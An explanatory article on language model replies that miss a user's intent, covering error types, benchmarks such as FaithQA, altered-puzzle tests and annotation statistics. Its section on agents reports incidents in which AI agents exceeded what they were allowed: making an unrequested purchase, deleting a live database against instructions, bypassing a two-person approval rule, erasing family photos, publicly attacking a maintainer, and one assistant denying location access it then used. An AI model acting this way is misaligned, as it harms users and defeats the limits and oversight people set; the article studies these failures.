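# How users detect and explain language model replies that miss the user's intent

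## What does it mean for a reply to miss the user's intent?

Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use a large language model, a program that produces text in response to text, to answer requests written in ordinary language. A reply misses the user's intent when it answers something other than what the person needed. This differs from a factual error because every statement in the reply can be true.

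A constructed example shows the difference between a factual error and a missed intent. A user writes, "How do I soften butter straight from the fridge? The cake has to go in the oven in twenty minutes." One model suggests cutting the butter into small cubes and spreading them on a plate, where they will soften in about ten minutes, and adds that butter melts at 60 degrees Celsius. The temperature is wrong (butter melts in the low thirties), but the user still bakes the cake on time. Another model suggests leaving the butter on the counter for an hour or two, until a finger pressed into it leaves a dent. Nothing in that reply is false, and it would work for a baker with a free afternoon, but it misses this user's intent because the butter won't be soft in time.

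The counter-top advice is a *miss*: a reply that does not serve the user's intent, whether or not its statements are true. The advice about cubes contains a factual error but is not a miss. A reply can also fail in both ways. If the false figure had been the softening time, the user would have followed the advice and ended up with hard butter. A fact-checker needs the reply and a reference book to find the wrong temperature, but also needs to know about the twenty minutes to find the miss. In a real conversation, the user may never have typed the relevant fact.

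### Wording, limits and goal

A user's *intent* is what they want the reply to achieve, including needs and limits they don't state. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026), a review of 198 papers on interactive AI systems, takes a similar definition from the philosophy of mind. Philosophers say that a desire or intention has "conditions of satisfaction", meaning what would have to be true for it to be fulfilled. The review uses "intent" for these conditions rather than for the state of mind behind them, so an idle wish and a firm plan can have the same intent.

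The condition in the butter request has three layers. The literal request is for a way to soften butter, and the stated limit is twenty minutes. The unstated goal, which most bakers would never think to spell out, is butter that the user can beat with sugar. Beating works air into soft butter, which helps the cake rise. Advice to melt the butter in a pan would fit a loose reading of the request and easily meet the time limit, but it would leave the user with a liquid that holds no air.

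*Claude's Constitution* (2026), a document Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, distinguishes three parts of a user's intent: the outcome they want from the immediate exchange, the deeper objective behind the request, and the unstated standards a reply should meet. A model can interpret a request too literally or too liberally. Someone who asks for a word that means happy may want several to choose from, so offering only one is too literal. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably does not want new content, so rewriting the argument is too liberal.

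Every message leaves some details open, and many of them are harmless. Ram and colleagues distinguish three cases. The user may not care, as when any plate will do for the butter. The user may have a definite answer in mind but not have conveyed it, as when the butter must stay solid and the message doesn't say so. The user may also care but not have decided yet, and will accept some options and reject others on seeing them. If the user has not settled on an answer, even a very careful reading of the message will not reveal one.

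### Goals that form on reading a reply

*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The model writes one in a neutral, formal tone. The user feels that it is not right but cannot say why, and cannot answer when asked what tone they would prefer. The next draft is too emotional, and a toned-down version is too distant. It takes several more turns for the user to realize that they want a narrative that is emotionally restrained but still personally revealing. They may have wanted this all along, or only come to want it during the exchange. Seeing drafts that were too emotional or too distant helped the user identify the right tone, which the direct question had not done.

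Part of the explanation is that people can recognise a good result that they could not have described. Ram and colleagues quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell." Inexperience adds to the difficulty. *Conversations in Space* (2026) cites earlier research in which non-expert users struggled to state their goals precisely and had no systematic way to evaluate the results.

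Kim and colleagues give the process a formal shape. Write I_t for the set of requirements that the user has formed by turn t of a conversation. The set only ever grows:

I_0 ⊆ I_1 ⊆ … ⊆ I_T

The user's intent at turn t, I_t, grows when a reply asks about a refinement the user was already disposed to accept, or contains a concrete example of one. At each turn, the user can express only what is already in I_t. For example, someone who wants a poem about an animal may realise, on reading a draft about a dog, that the subject should be a pet. They could not have asked for a pet before reading the draft.

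Kim and colleagues then built simulated users on these rules and instructed two small models to help these users discover what they wanted. Llama-3.1-8B mainly asked clarifying questions that the simulated users could not answer, and its discovery score on a drawing task fell from 45.6 to 40.0 percent. Qwen3-8B tended to offer concrete options, and its score in creative writing rose from 35.2 to 39.0 percent. This illustrates the theory more than it tests it, because the simulated users were designed to be unable to answer such questions. In a separate study, 75 crowdworkers were more satisfied, and finished sooner, with a model that Kim and colleagues had trained on the simulations. That is encouraging for the training method, but it does not establish that real goals form the way the equations describe. Kim and colleagues acknowledge two simplifications: real users sometimes abandon a requirement,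 and some begin with no direction and build their goal from whatever the model shows them.

This makes "miss" a slightly awkward word. The formal first essay does not match the user's final intent, but no reader could have predicted that from the message. It seems fair to call the essay a miss, because it did not satisfy the user, but unfair to call it a misreading.

### Why a familiar pattern can displace the request

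The butter request is different because the user explicitly stated the detail that mattered. A rough understanding of how models learn to write helps explain how a model could still give the counter-top advice.

A language model first learns to predict the next words in a very large body of text. It writes by repeatedly adding a likely piece of text to what it has received. According to *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), developers usually then fine-tune the model on instructions and responses, and may train it further on human preferences between responses. This later training makes the model treat text as a request to fulfil instead of a passage to continue. Patterns from the original text can persist because the later training builds on the model that the earlier training produced.

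Many recipes advise leaving cold butter out until it is soft. The opening question makes that advice a likely continuation, but the sentence about the oven ought to make it unlikely. If the link between "soften butter" and the standard advice is strong enough, the model can give that advice despite the deadline. In *A Survey of LLM Alignment*, Chang, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe something similar for vague requests, where a model may generate content that reflects the preferences of its training data. They assert this effect without testing it, so their account is a reason to look for it but does not estimate how common it is.

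An *answer by association* is a reply that follows a pattern common in the training data when the request called for something else. Unlike "miss," the term specifies a cause. The baker can see that an hour on the counter does not fit into twenty minutes, but not why the model suggested it. The model may have followed the usual recipe text, treated "in the oven in twenty minutes" as a baking time, or followed a developer's instruction to prefer whichever method gives the best texture. Each of these would produce the same reply, so the baker can only infer which one occurred. Testing these explanations requires changing the request and seeing how the reply changes. Researchers do this with altered puzzles, which are well-known puzzles edited so that the usual answer no longer fits.

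### Grounding

People also often misunderstand one another, and they have routines for catching it. The psychologist Herbert Clark and his co-workers called these routines *grounding*, which is how partners in a conversation establish that they understand each other. According to Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, people aim for understanding "sufficient for current purposes" rather than perfect understanding, which is out of reach.

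In Clark and Brennan's first example, taken from a collection of recorded British speech, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. Barbara repeats "have a car?" and tells him no only after he confirms with "yeah." On their account, Alan had uttered a question at the start but had not yet succeeded in asking it. A contribution to a conversation has a presentation phase, in which one person says something, and an acceptance phase, in which the partner gives evidence of understanding it. The contribution is complete only when both phases have happened.

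Evidence that a listener has understood may be a nod, an "uh huh," steady attention, or a next turn that fits. When the next turn does not fit, the speaker learns that something has gone wrong. Clark and Brennan illustrate this with a comic exchange in which Miss Dimple asks Chico where she can get hold of him, and he warns her that he is very ticklish. She sees the mistake and asks where he lives, and he tells her that he lives with his brother.

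A chatbot user has much less evidence to work with. The model doesn't nod or look puzzled, so the reply itself is the main evidence of how it processed the request. A fluent reply on the right topic also looks very much like one that fits the request. Chico's answer is an obvious misunderstanding, but a paragraph about softening butter appears to answer a question about softening butter until the reader reaches the words "an hour or two." In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) looked for grounding in records of real chats. They use the vocabulary of grounding to describe observable moves in the conversation, and do not claim that the model has any genuine understanding.

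### What the evidence can show

Researchers learn about misses from users' own reports, from conversation logs and from constructed tests.

Reports from interviews, surveys or public complaints come closest to intent, because the baker can tell a researcher about the deadline and the sugar. But people can report only the misses they noticed, and they can only guess at the model's inner workings. Logs record what people typed in ordinary use, and they cover far more people than anyone could interview, but they don't record why people typed it. If a user leaves after one reply, the log cannot show whether the reply was good or the user gave up. Some of these departures will be invisible failures, which are failed exchanges with no overt sign of trouble. Constructed tests let a researcher fix the right answer in advance and change one feature of the request at a time. They therefore provide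 the best evidence about causes, but they are a poor guide to how often ordinary users encounter a miss.

Several of the log studies use WildChat, a public collection of about one million ChatGPT conversations. Zhao and colleagues gathered it between April 2023 and May 2024 by giving people free access to the models if they agreed to share their transcripts. About three quarters of the conversations used GPT-3.5 and the rest used GPT-4. Both models have long been superseded, so failure rates from WildChat may not hold for current assistants. Only about 41 percent of the conversations go beyond a single exchange. In the others, the user never wrote a second message, which is where an objection would appear.

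Studies of WildChat also don't all use the same subset of it. Shaikh and colleagues took one English conversation per user. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) uses a random sample of 100,000 English conversations that excludes immediate refusals and chats tagged as adversarial or explicit. The two studies' percentages are therefore calculated from different sets of conversations. A later release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025, but the analysis in *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) stops before September 2024 because huge spikes of apparently non-conversational traffic distort the later months.

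Researchers often use a *model annotator*, a language model that labels conversations in place of a human reader, because there are too many conversations for people to read. Shaikh and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and included their definitions in its instructions. To check its labels, three of them labelled ten dialogues from each of their three datasets by hand. The model scored a macro F1 of 0.75 against those labels, where 1 is perfect. Macro F1 accounts for both false alarms and missed cases, and gives each type of label equal weight.

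Human readers disagree too, and *Cohen's kappa* measures how far two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce. The correction is necessary because raters who do not know the right answer will still agree some of the time, a point that McHugh credits to Jacob Cohen, the statistician who devised the measure. If p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e the share that chance would produce, then

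κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Kappa is 1 for full agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. If two readers each mark 10 of 100 replies as misses, and five of those are the same replies, they agree on 90 replies. Because both readers call most replies fine, they would agree on 82 by chance alone, so kappa is only 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44.

In the study by Shaikh and colleagues, human annotators reached an average kappa of 0.71 after discussing their early disagreements and relabelling the material. A high kappa shows that annotators apply a definition in the same way, but they can still be wrong about what the user wanted. For example, two annotators who both forget that the butter had to stay solid could agree that melting it was good advice.

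## What kinds of error do such replies contain?

A reply can miss the user's intent by leaving out part of the request, misreading part of it, filling in a missing fact without saying so, adding more than the user asked for, or serving a different goal. These labels describe how the reply differs from the request, not why the model wrote it.

Suppose a user writes, "Give me a recipe for a main course. It has to feed six, be vegetarian, take under an hour and need no oven." A chickpea curry that cooks on the hob in forty minutes would do. Each reply below contains an error.

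| Type of error | Reply | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out a part | A mushroom lasagne for six, ready in fifty minutes | It bakes in an oven |
| Misreads a part | A bean chilli for six with "only twenty minutes' work" and two hours of simmering | The hour covers only the hands-on work |
| Silently assumes a missing fact | A lentil dal for six, ready in half an hour in a pressure cooker | The user never mentioned owning a pressure cooker |
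| Adds more than the user asked for | The chickpea curry, with two starters, a dessert and a wine list | The user has to dig out the recipe |
| Serves another goal | A guide to adapting oven recipes for the hob | There is nothing to cook from |

The padded curry reply is an *over-response*, which Shaikh and colleagues define as a turn containing more than the other person "reasonably asked for." They applied the label to 45 percent of assistant turns in real chats. In their example, a user asks for a story and the assistant supplies both a story and a plan for writing one. They connect this with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, the principle that speakers should give as much information as the exchange needs and no more. Over-responding can also be a way to handle uncertainty, because an assistant that supplies both the plan and the story does not have to ask which one the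 user wanted.

The word "reasonably" leaves room for judgement. Few cooks would object to an unrequested warning that dried kidney beans need a hard boil before they simmer. An over-response also doesn't always miss the user's intent, since the padded curry recipe still lets the user make dinner.

### Intent hallucination

*Beyond Facts* (Hao, Yu and You, 2025) uses the term *intent hallucination* for a reply that omits or misinterprets part of what the query asked for. "Hallucination" usually refers to false or invented statements, but these replies, like other misses, can be accurate. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey, uses "faithfulness hallucination" for almost the same thing, but its definition also covers requirements that the query only implies, while Hao and colleagues work mainly from the conditions it states.

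GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, splits each query into "intent constraints", short statements that each express one requirement. It checks that the query comes with all the material it needs, picks out the subject, action and context, and sorts the requirements by importance. Place, time, subject and action are mandatory, quantities and qualifiers are important, and anything else is optional, including exclusions such as "no oven."

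Hao and colleagues use C(q) for the set of constraints in a query q. An intent hallucination occurs when the model works from a different set, Ĉ(q), in which a constraint is missing or altered. Nobody can observe Ĉ(q) directly, so the researchers check which constraints in C(q) the reply satisfies. However, an unmet constraint does not prove that the model was working from a different set.

The result is a number from 0 to 10 called the Constraint Score. GPT-4o marks each constraint as satisfied or not, and mandatory, important and optional constraints carry weights of 3, 2 and 1:

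W_t = 3·|C_m| + 2·|C_i| + 1·|C_o|

CS = 10 × W_s / W_t

Here |C_m|, |C_i| and |C_o| are the numbers of constraints in the three groups, and W_s is the same weighted sum for only the satisfied constraints.

The dinner request can plausibly be split into six constraints: three mandatory (provide a recipe, make it a main course, keep it under an hour), two important (six servings, vegetarian) and one optional (no oven). These have weights of 3, 2 and 1 each, for a total of 14. The lasagne fails only the oven constraint, so it scores 10 × 13/14, or about 9.3, and Hao and colleagues treat a score of 9 or more as strong adherence. The two-hour chilli scores 10 × 11/14, or about 7.9, which they would call partial. But a user without an oven could still cook the chilli, though it would be late, and couldn't cook the lasagne at all. Hao and colleagues chose the weights by intuition, and a particular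 user may rank the requirements differently. The dal and the padded curry would both score 10, because the formula has no deduction for unstated assumptions or extra material.

To validate the Constraint Score, five student annotators graded 1,000 replies to factual and creative writing tasks. The score had a mean squared error of 0.50 against their grades, compared with 4.72 for a baseline in which a model simply rated each reply from 1 to 10. However, the annotators also calculated their grades from the list of constraints, so the result shows only that GPT-4o applies the rubric much as people do.

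### What the tests found

Hao and colleagues used GPT-4 to write FaithQA, a dataset of 20,068 queries, then had a model and human experts check them. Of these, 5,000 test omission by asking for lists of facts, stories or poems that meet several conditions, such as a poem with exactly seven words in every line. The other 15,068 test misinterpretation by withholding a document that the task requires.

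They tested seven models available in 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Sonnet, two sizes of Llama 3, and Mistral 7B. To limit costs, they used random samples of 150 queries for each category and difficulty level. The table shows, for four of these models, the percentage of replies with a perfect score of 10.

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
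| Lists of facts | 49 | 37 | 57 | 20 |
| Stories | 38 | 34 | 29 | 8 |
| Poems | 40 | 60 | 51 | 7 |
| Judging a response, one item missing | 9 | 29 | 7 | 23 |
| Relating three articles, one missing | 12 | 15 | 7 | 22 |
| Summarising three articles, one missing | 6 | 9 | 4 | 11 |

Many of the imperfect lists were accurate. Depending on topic and difficulty, 30 to 64 percent of GPT-4o's imperfect lists passed a fact-check, compared with 84 to 98 percent of the smaller Llama model's. Because the larger models' imperfect lists were accurate less often, a fact-check should catch more of them. This contradicts Hao and colleagues' conclusion that fact-checking becomes less useful as models grow.

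Asked for three European explorers who sailed around the world before the eighteenth century and were not born in England or Portugal, GPT-4o listed Ferdinand Magellan and noted in the same line that he was originally from Portugal. The text shows only that the disqualifying fact appeared beside the answer, although Hao and colleagues take such remarks as a sign that models "know" when they are omitting something. Magellan's inclusion also makes this a poor example of a factually sound reply, since he died in the Philippines before his expedition got home.

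Hao and colleagues report that performance declines consistently as the number of constraints grows, but for the lists of facts, the share of perfect replies fell in 16 of the 21 model-topic combinations and rose in the other five. The comparison is also confounded because they built the queries with few constraints around well-known concepts and those with more constraints around obscure ones, so the harder queries also required rarer knowledge.

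Newer experiments vary the number of instructions more cleanly. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) gave three models between one and twenty instructions that a program could check, such as "use the word 'therefore'" or "write at most 50 words." With one instruction, all three models complied about 96 percent of the time. With twenty, the rate was 60 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 43 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20 percent for GPT-5-mini. In one case, GPT-5-mini was given eight instructions and followed the one to write in JSON, a strict data format. Doing so broke four of the others, including one to add a section under a heading, and nothing alerted the user. Some failures were unavoidable because Anand and Chattaraj combined instructions at random, and certain pairs contradict each other. No reply can satisfy both a 50-word maximum and a 150-word minimum,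 though a model could point out the conflict.

The arrangement and kind of instructions matter as well as their number. *LIFT* (2026) found that, with the number of constraints per section held fixed, constraints elsewhere in a document had only a mild effect on leading models but continued to worsen the performance of smaller ones. In long conversations with many constraints, the models in *ComplexIF* (2026) satisfied only 37.5 percent of the constraints that a program could verify, which mostly concern format. They met 90.6 percent of requirements such as keeping to a persona or scope, so a user may get a reply with suitable content in the wrong format.

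### When a document is missing

In the missing-material test, the model cannot fulfill the request as written. One version asks it to judge how well a response answers a query, based on an article, but omits one of the three. Another asks for an analysis of three articles and supplies only two. The model should notice the gap and either ask for the missing item or decline the task. None of the seven models gave a perfect reply more than 29 percent of the time on any of these tasks.

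Some replies invented the missing article and analysed it alongside the real ones. In a few cases the model said that its third article was hypothetical before using it, so the user still does not get a real comparison but knows which part to discard. Other replies changed the task. When the query was missing, GPT-4o assessed how well the response summarised the article, which needs only those two items.

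Hao and colleagues count all of this as misinterpretation, because the model responds to something that was not in the query. The invented article seems closer to the pressure cooker in the dal recipe, since both replies rely on a missing item as if it were there.

A smaller and newer experiment suggests that some of this gap-filling is a default that users can switch off. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) gave two models reference material that covered only part of each question. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 140 of the 196 uncovered parts (71 percent), and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 161 of 178 (90 percent). Adding one sentence that instructed the models to stay within the material lowered the rates to 0 percent for Claude and 6 percent for Llama, but Llama then withheld answers on 7 percent of the parts that the material did cover. The sample prompts that Hao and colleagues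 print contain no such sentence, so their failure rates may reflect what models do by default as much as what they can notice.

### Where the types blur

The two-hour chilli counts as a misreading because the reply mentions "only twenty minutes' work." Without that phrase, the same recipe could come from a model that had ignored the time limit. The same ambiguity arises with another of Hao and colleagues' queries, which asks for explorers from Spain. GPT-4o again offers Magellan, explaining that he sailed under the Spanish flag. They classify this as an omission of "from Spain," but it looks at least as much like a misreading, with "from Spain" taken to mean "in the service of Spain."

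The wording of the request can also be at fault. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey, attributes misread goals to both poorly expressed objectives and poor comprehension of them. In a recipe request, "take under an hour" is slightly ambiguous because recipe writers often separate preparation from cooking time. The model didn't create that ambiguity, but a user could fairly blame it for choosing the less natural reading without saying so.

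A model sometimes drops a requirement because it conflicts with another one. *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026) describes a planning system whose user wants two trucks to drive to their targets in parallel. The language model first plans two parallel journeys. When a checking tool reports that the trucks would collide, the model may send them one after the other instead. The new plan is safe and passes every check, but the trucks no longer drive in parallel as the user asked. The user might well have accepted this compromise if the system had presented it as one.

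Models differ in how openly they handle such conflicts. In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models on 86 everyday tasks with a simulated user. Most of the GPT and Claude models explained that the requirements conflicted and offered a feasible alternative. Qwen models, and especially Google models, more often broke or changed a requirement without clearly saying so. When facts were missing, most GPT and Claude models stated their assumptions, while the others often did not.

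An unstated assumption is not always an error. A model giving a recipe can reasonably assume that the cook owns a pan, and asking about it would be tiresome. In an example from Song and colleagues, a parent wants to limit a child's tablet use. Claude asks which device it is, while GPT gives instructions for several devices. Parents would differ on whether the question is welcome or a delay.

In an example from *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), a model is asked for a total in dollars from a word problem that contains no prices. When the question begins "Given that Jones was born in Ohio," the model replies that the total cannot be determined, but when it begins "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3," the model answers $42. The paper classifies this as a failure to question a made-up figure, but a user who writes "given that" may be asking the model to suppose the price,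 which would make $42 correct. The clearer error occurred with reading passages, where some models wrongly attributed the invented premise to the passage.

### Systems that act for the user

An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions on a user's behalf, such as running code or placing orders. Agents make the same kinds of error, but the result may be a purchase or a deleted file instead of a paragraph. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 695 incidents from two public databases of AI failures and sorted them into 12 failure modes. Some arise during the interaction, some during attempts to recover from an error, and some over repeated use. An incident can belong to several modes.

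The most common mode is *boundary violation*, in which the agent goes beyond "what the user understood they had delegated" in the current task. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, to find cheap eggs nearby. It bought a dozen with his card for about $31. The equivalent in a chat window would be an unwanted paragraph about where to order eggs. Wang and colleagues point out that a system that could only report would have returned a list, so the harm depended partly on the agent's permissions.

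In another boundary violation, a student asked Playground AI, an image tool, to make her headshot look more professional, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. The tool may have misinterpreted "professional" or added changes to the ones she wanted, and the picture alone isn't enough to tell which. In a third case, an agent built on a tool called OpenClaw was supposed to contribute code to a project. When a volunteer maintainer rejected its contribution, it published a post accusing him of discriminatory gatekeeping, which served no goal its user had set.

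Wang and colleagues assigned 261 incidents to boundary violation. Two of the researchers independently coded a fifth of the collection, and their agreement on this mode was high (kappa = 0.89). However, the mode also includes cases where users did not know what the system could access. Snapchat's My AI, for example, told a user that it had no access to their location and then named the nearest McDonald's. The 261 incidents therefore include more than cases of agents doing too much. They also do not show how often boundary violations happen, because the databases contain only publicly reported failures.

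The scheme also separates errors that look alike to the user. Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. Judged against the request, the error is an omission of a stated limit. Wang and colleagues classify it as insufficient control because they focus on what the user could see, stop or undo. They have a separate mode for permissions that outlive their purpose. Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug, which let it bypass a rule requiring two people to approve changes. It took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

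### What a user can spot

Users can usually recognize an over-response, or a reply that serves another goal, by reading it. Someone who wanted one recipe can see that the reply also includes a dessert and a wine list, or that it offers a guide to adapting recipes instead of a recipe.

Users have to look back at the request to detect omissions. A user without an oven would probably notice "Preheat the oven," but a missing item in a list of twenty is much easier to overlook. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found a related problem in models that check clinical notes. Unlike an added error, an omission leaves no words for the model to quote. Re-examination confirmed 32.2 percent of the wrong doses the models had flagged, but only 6.1 percent of the omissions they had flagged. An automated search for better instructions produced a simple remedy of listing what the note should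 contain and checking for each item. This evidence concerns models, but a person who asked for a recipe with four limits can also check the reply against each one.

A misreading is sometimes visible in the reply, as when the chilli recipe mentions twenty minutes' work. Otherwise the user has to compare the reply with what they meant, because the request may support both readings.

To find silent assumptions, users have to look for facts that the reply relies on but nobody supplied. Song and colleagues imagine a traveller without a car who books accommodation from an itinerary, then discovers that the plan depends on driving. If a reply discusses a document, the user may need to open the files to confirm that the document exists and contains the quoted claim.

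With agents, even a careful reading of the reply may not reveal an error. One user in Wang and colleagues' collection asked Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop and could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs was gone. In another incident, Lovable's coding agent wrote an access check that blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw. To find it, a user who cannot read code would have had to try logging in as someone who should have been kept out.

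## Do models answer a familiar question instead of the one asked?

If a user lists four requirements, the last being "no oven", and the model suggests a lasagne, it may have fallen back on a popular recipe or lost track of the last requirement. The reply alone doesn't show which. Altered puzzles make it easier to tell such explanations apart, because the researcher knows the familiar answer in advance. The researcher takes a puzzle that many websites reprint, keeps most of its wording, and changes the detail that made it hard. If the model still gives the familiar answer, it has probably responded to the original puzzle.

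### A river crossing for one goat

The puzzle of the wolf, the goat and the cabbage goes back to a manuscript by the eighth-century scholar Alcuin, according to the Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *River Crossing Puzzle*. A man must take all three across a river in a boat that holds only him and one of them. The wolf will eat the goat if he leaves those two alone together, and the goat will eat the cabbage if he leaves those two alone. The usual solution takes seven crossings. He takes the goat over, returns alone, takes the wolf over, brings the goat back, takes the cabbage over, returns alone, and takes the goat over again.

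Suppose a user writes, "A man is at a river with a wolf, a goat and a cabbage. His boat holds him and one of them. Only the goat has to get across. How does he do it?" The man needs only to row the goat over, because the wolf and the cabbage are safe together. The solution to the classic puzzle also begins with the goat, so a model that reproduces it gets the first step right but then adds unnecessary crossings. On the fourth crossing, the man rows the goat back to where it started, which makes sense only if the wolf and the cabbage have to cross too.

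The test works only if the edit changes the correct answer. If the user had only changed the boat's color, seven crossings would still be correct, and the user could not tell from the reply how the model arrived at that answer.

Models have made this mistake on even simpler versions. In an online forum thread, *So a man and a goat are trying to get across*, someone asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, how a man with a boat and a goat can cross a river. The question included no wolf or cabbage. In ChatGPT's reply, the man takes the goat over, returns alone, "picks up the boat", crosses again and then "retrieves the goat". The Decoder's *LLMs give ridiculous answers to a simple river crossing puzzle* describes models sometimes proposing five crossings instead of one for a version with two chickens and a boat that holds both. When a user said the farmer did not need to cross at all, GPT-4o planned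 nine crossings. These cases show that the error happens but not how often, since GPT-4o dates from 2024 and people tend to share the funniest failures.

### Ninety-seven puzzles with the difficulty removed

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) ran the test on a larger scale in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*. They collected 97 well-known puzzles and edited each one by hand to make the answer obvious. In one original, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The task is to work out whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, and proving it takes some arithmetic with remainders. The altered version has 15 purple chameleons, so each one can meet a yellow one and the whole island turns maroon.

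A wrong answer to the altered version could still mean that the model cannot work out what happens when two equal groups pair off. To check this, Malek and colleagues retold 64 of the altered puzzles in new settings with the same logic. The chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and whenever fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third. A model that cannot do the reasoning should fail on the football fans as well. If it fails only on the chameleons, the likely cause is the wording, which is the main difference between the two puzzles.

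The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models. The number in each heading is the number of puzzles.

| Model version | Original (97) | Altered (97) | Altered (64) | Retold (64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 75.3 | 19.6 | 33 | 52 |
| o1, December 2024 | 86.7 | 59.8 | 50 | 59 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 77.3 | 48.5 | 55 | 63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 93.8 | 62.9 | 55 | 66 |
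| o3, April 2025 | 87.6 | 74.2 | 75 | 80 |

All ten models that attempted the full set did worse on the easy versions than on the hard ones. The drop ranged from 13 points for o3 to 62 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model. (The paper's text gives a range of 9 to 54 points, which does not match its table.) OpenAI's o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They did better than GPT-4o, but o1 still missed two in five questions that were meant to be obvious.

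All nine models that attempted the retold puzzles did better on them than on the altered ones, with the average score rising from about 52 to 62 percent. The 5-point gain for o3 is only about three puzzles, so the consistent direction across models is stronger evidence than any one model's score. Familiar wording can't explain all the errors, because the models still got more than a third of the retold puzzles wrong, even though these had no famous original to copy.

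The way Malek and colleagues chose the puzzles makes both differences look larger. They told the people who wrote the altered versions to check that large models still failed them, and to try another edit if the models did not. The scores therefore show that such failures are easy to find, but a random edit to a famous puzzle might cause fewer of them. A model wrote each retold version, and the researchers kept it only if the same model could then solve it. At least seven of the nine models were not used in this filtering, and their scores rose too, by 5 to 19 points. But a puzzle that one model can solve is probably easier for the others as well, so some of that gain may come from the selection.

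### Steps that belong to the original

The text of a reply can reveal more than its final answer. Malek and colleagues read eight models' solutions to altered puzzles, looking for assumptions or steps that the model had wrongly carried over from the original puzzle or its solution. They left out o3 and DeepSeek's R1, which often gave only an answer. These errors appeared in 80 of Gemini 1.5 Pro's 97 solutions, 76 of GPT-4o's and 38 of o1's. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the fewest, with 34. In the extreme cases, the model reproduced almost the entire original solution and reached a wrong answer, as o1 did 22 times.

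Imported steps account for most but not all of the errors. o1 got 39 altered puzzles wrong, and 32 of those solutions contained material from an original puzzle. GPT-4o got 78 wrong, and 63 of those did. About a fifth of each model's wrong answers had no visible trace of the original.

One of the original puzzles is the Linda problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman devised. It describes Linda as an outspoken woman who studied philosophy and cares about social justice, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many people choose the second option, although two conditions together can never be more likely than one of them alone. The altered version says in the description that Linda is active in the feminist movement, then asks whether she is more likely to be that or a bank teller. o1 chose the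 bank teller and explained that adding a condition cannot make an event more likely. Neither option in the altered version adds a condition to the other, so the explanation fits only the original problem. o1 was probably answering that problem, since a careless slip would be unlikely to produce such an explanation.

Sometimes a model changes the facts to fit the old answer. An old riddle asks how many ducks are in a line if one duck has two ahead of it, one has two behind it, and one is in the middle. The answer is three. An altered version puts two ducks in front of a chicken, two behind it and one to its left, so there are five ducks. o1 still answered three, on the grounds that "the chicken" was a duck nicknamed "Chicken".

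In another puzzle, four people and their supplies have to cross a river in a boat that carries 100 kilograms. The altered version raises the limit to 300. Claude 3.5 Sonnet calculated the total load as 290 kilograms and noted that this was within the limit, but then claimed that they could not all go at once "because the boat can only carry 300kg". It proposed five crossings. The original puzzle needs nine, so the model had carried over the method of shuttling back and forth rather than the old answer.

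A correct answer can also contain steps carried over from the familiar question, as 13 of GPT-4o's solutions did. o1 answered the altered chameleon question correctly, but only by working through the remainder argument from the original and finding that it no longer ruled the outcome out. That does not prove the outcome is possible, and o1 never mentioned that the purple and yellow chameleons could pair off. In an anecdote from International Policy Digest, the writer gave ChatGPT a river-crossing puzzle with a toothless wolf, a dead goat and a plastic cabbage. The reply repeated the old warning about leaving the wrong items together, then took the cabbage over first, which in the original puzzle would have left the wolf free to eat the goat. The plan suited the new puzzle but the explanation still described the old one, so a user who checked only the plan would have found nothing wrong.

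### Errors in the reasoning, and the effect of a better prompt

In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles by hand, each with a different answer from the original. They tested eleven models from 2025 and earlier, all of which were nearly perfect on the originals. On the variants, o3 scored highest with 60 percent, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 58 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 with 54 percent. GPT-4o scored 30 percent, and the five smaller open models scored between 22 and 50 percent.

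According to the paper's abstract, models do significantly worse than humans on the variants, but the paper gives no human score. The "human accuracy" in one of its charts refers to people grading the models' answers. The study didn't measure how well people do on these puzzles, though most would probably score above 30 percent.

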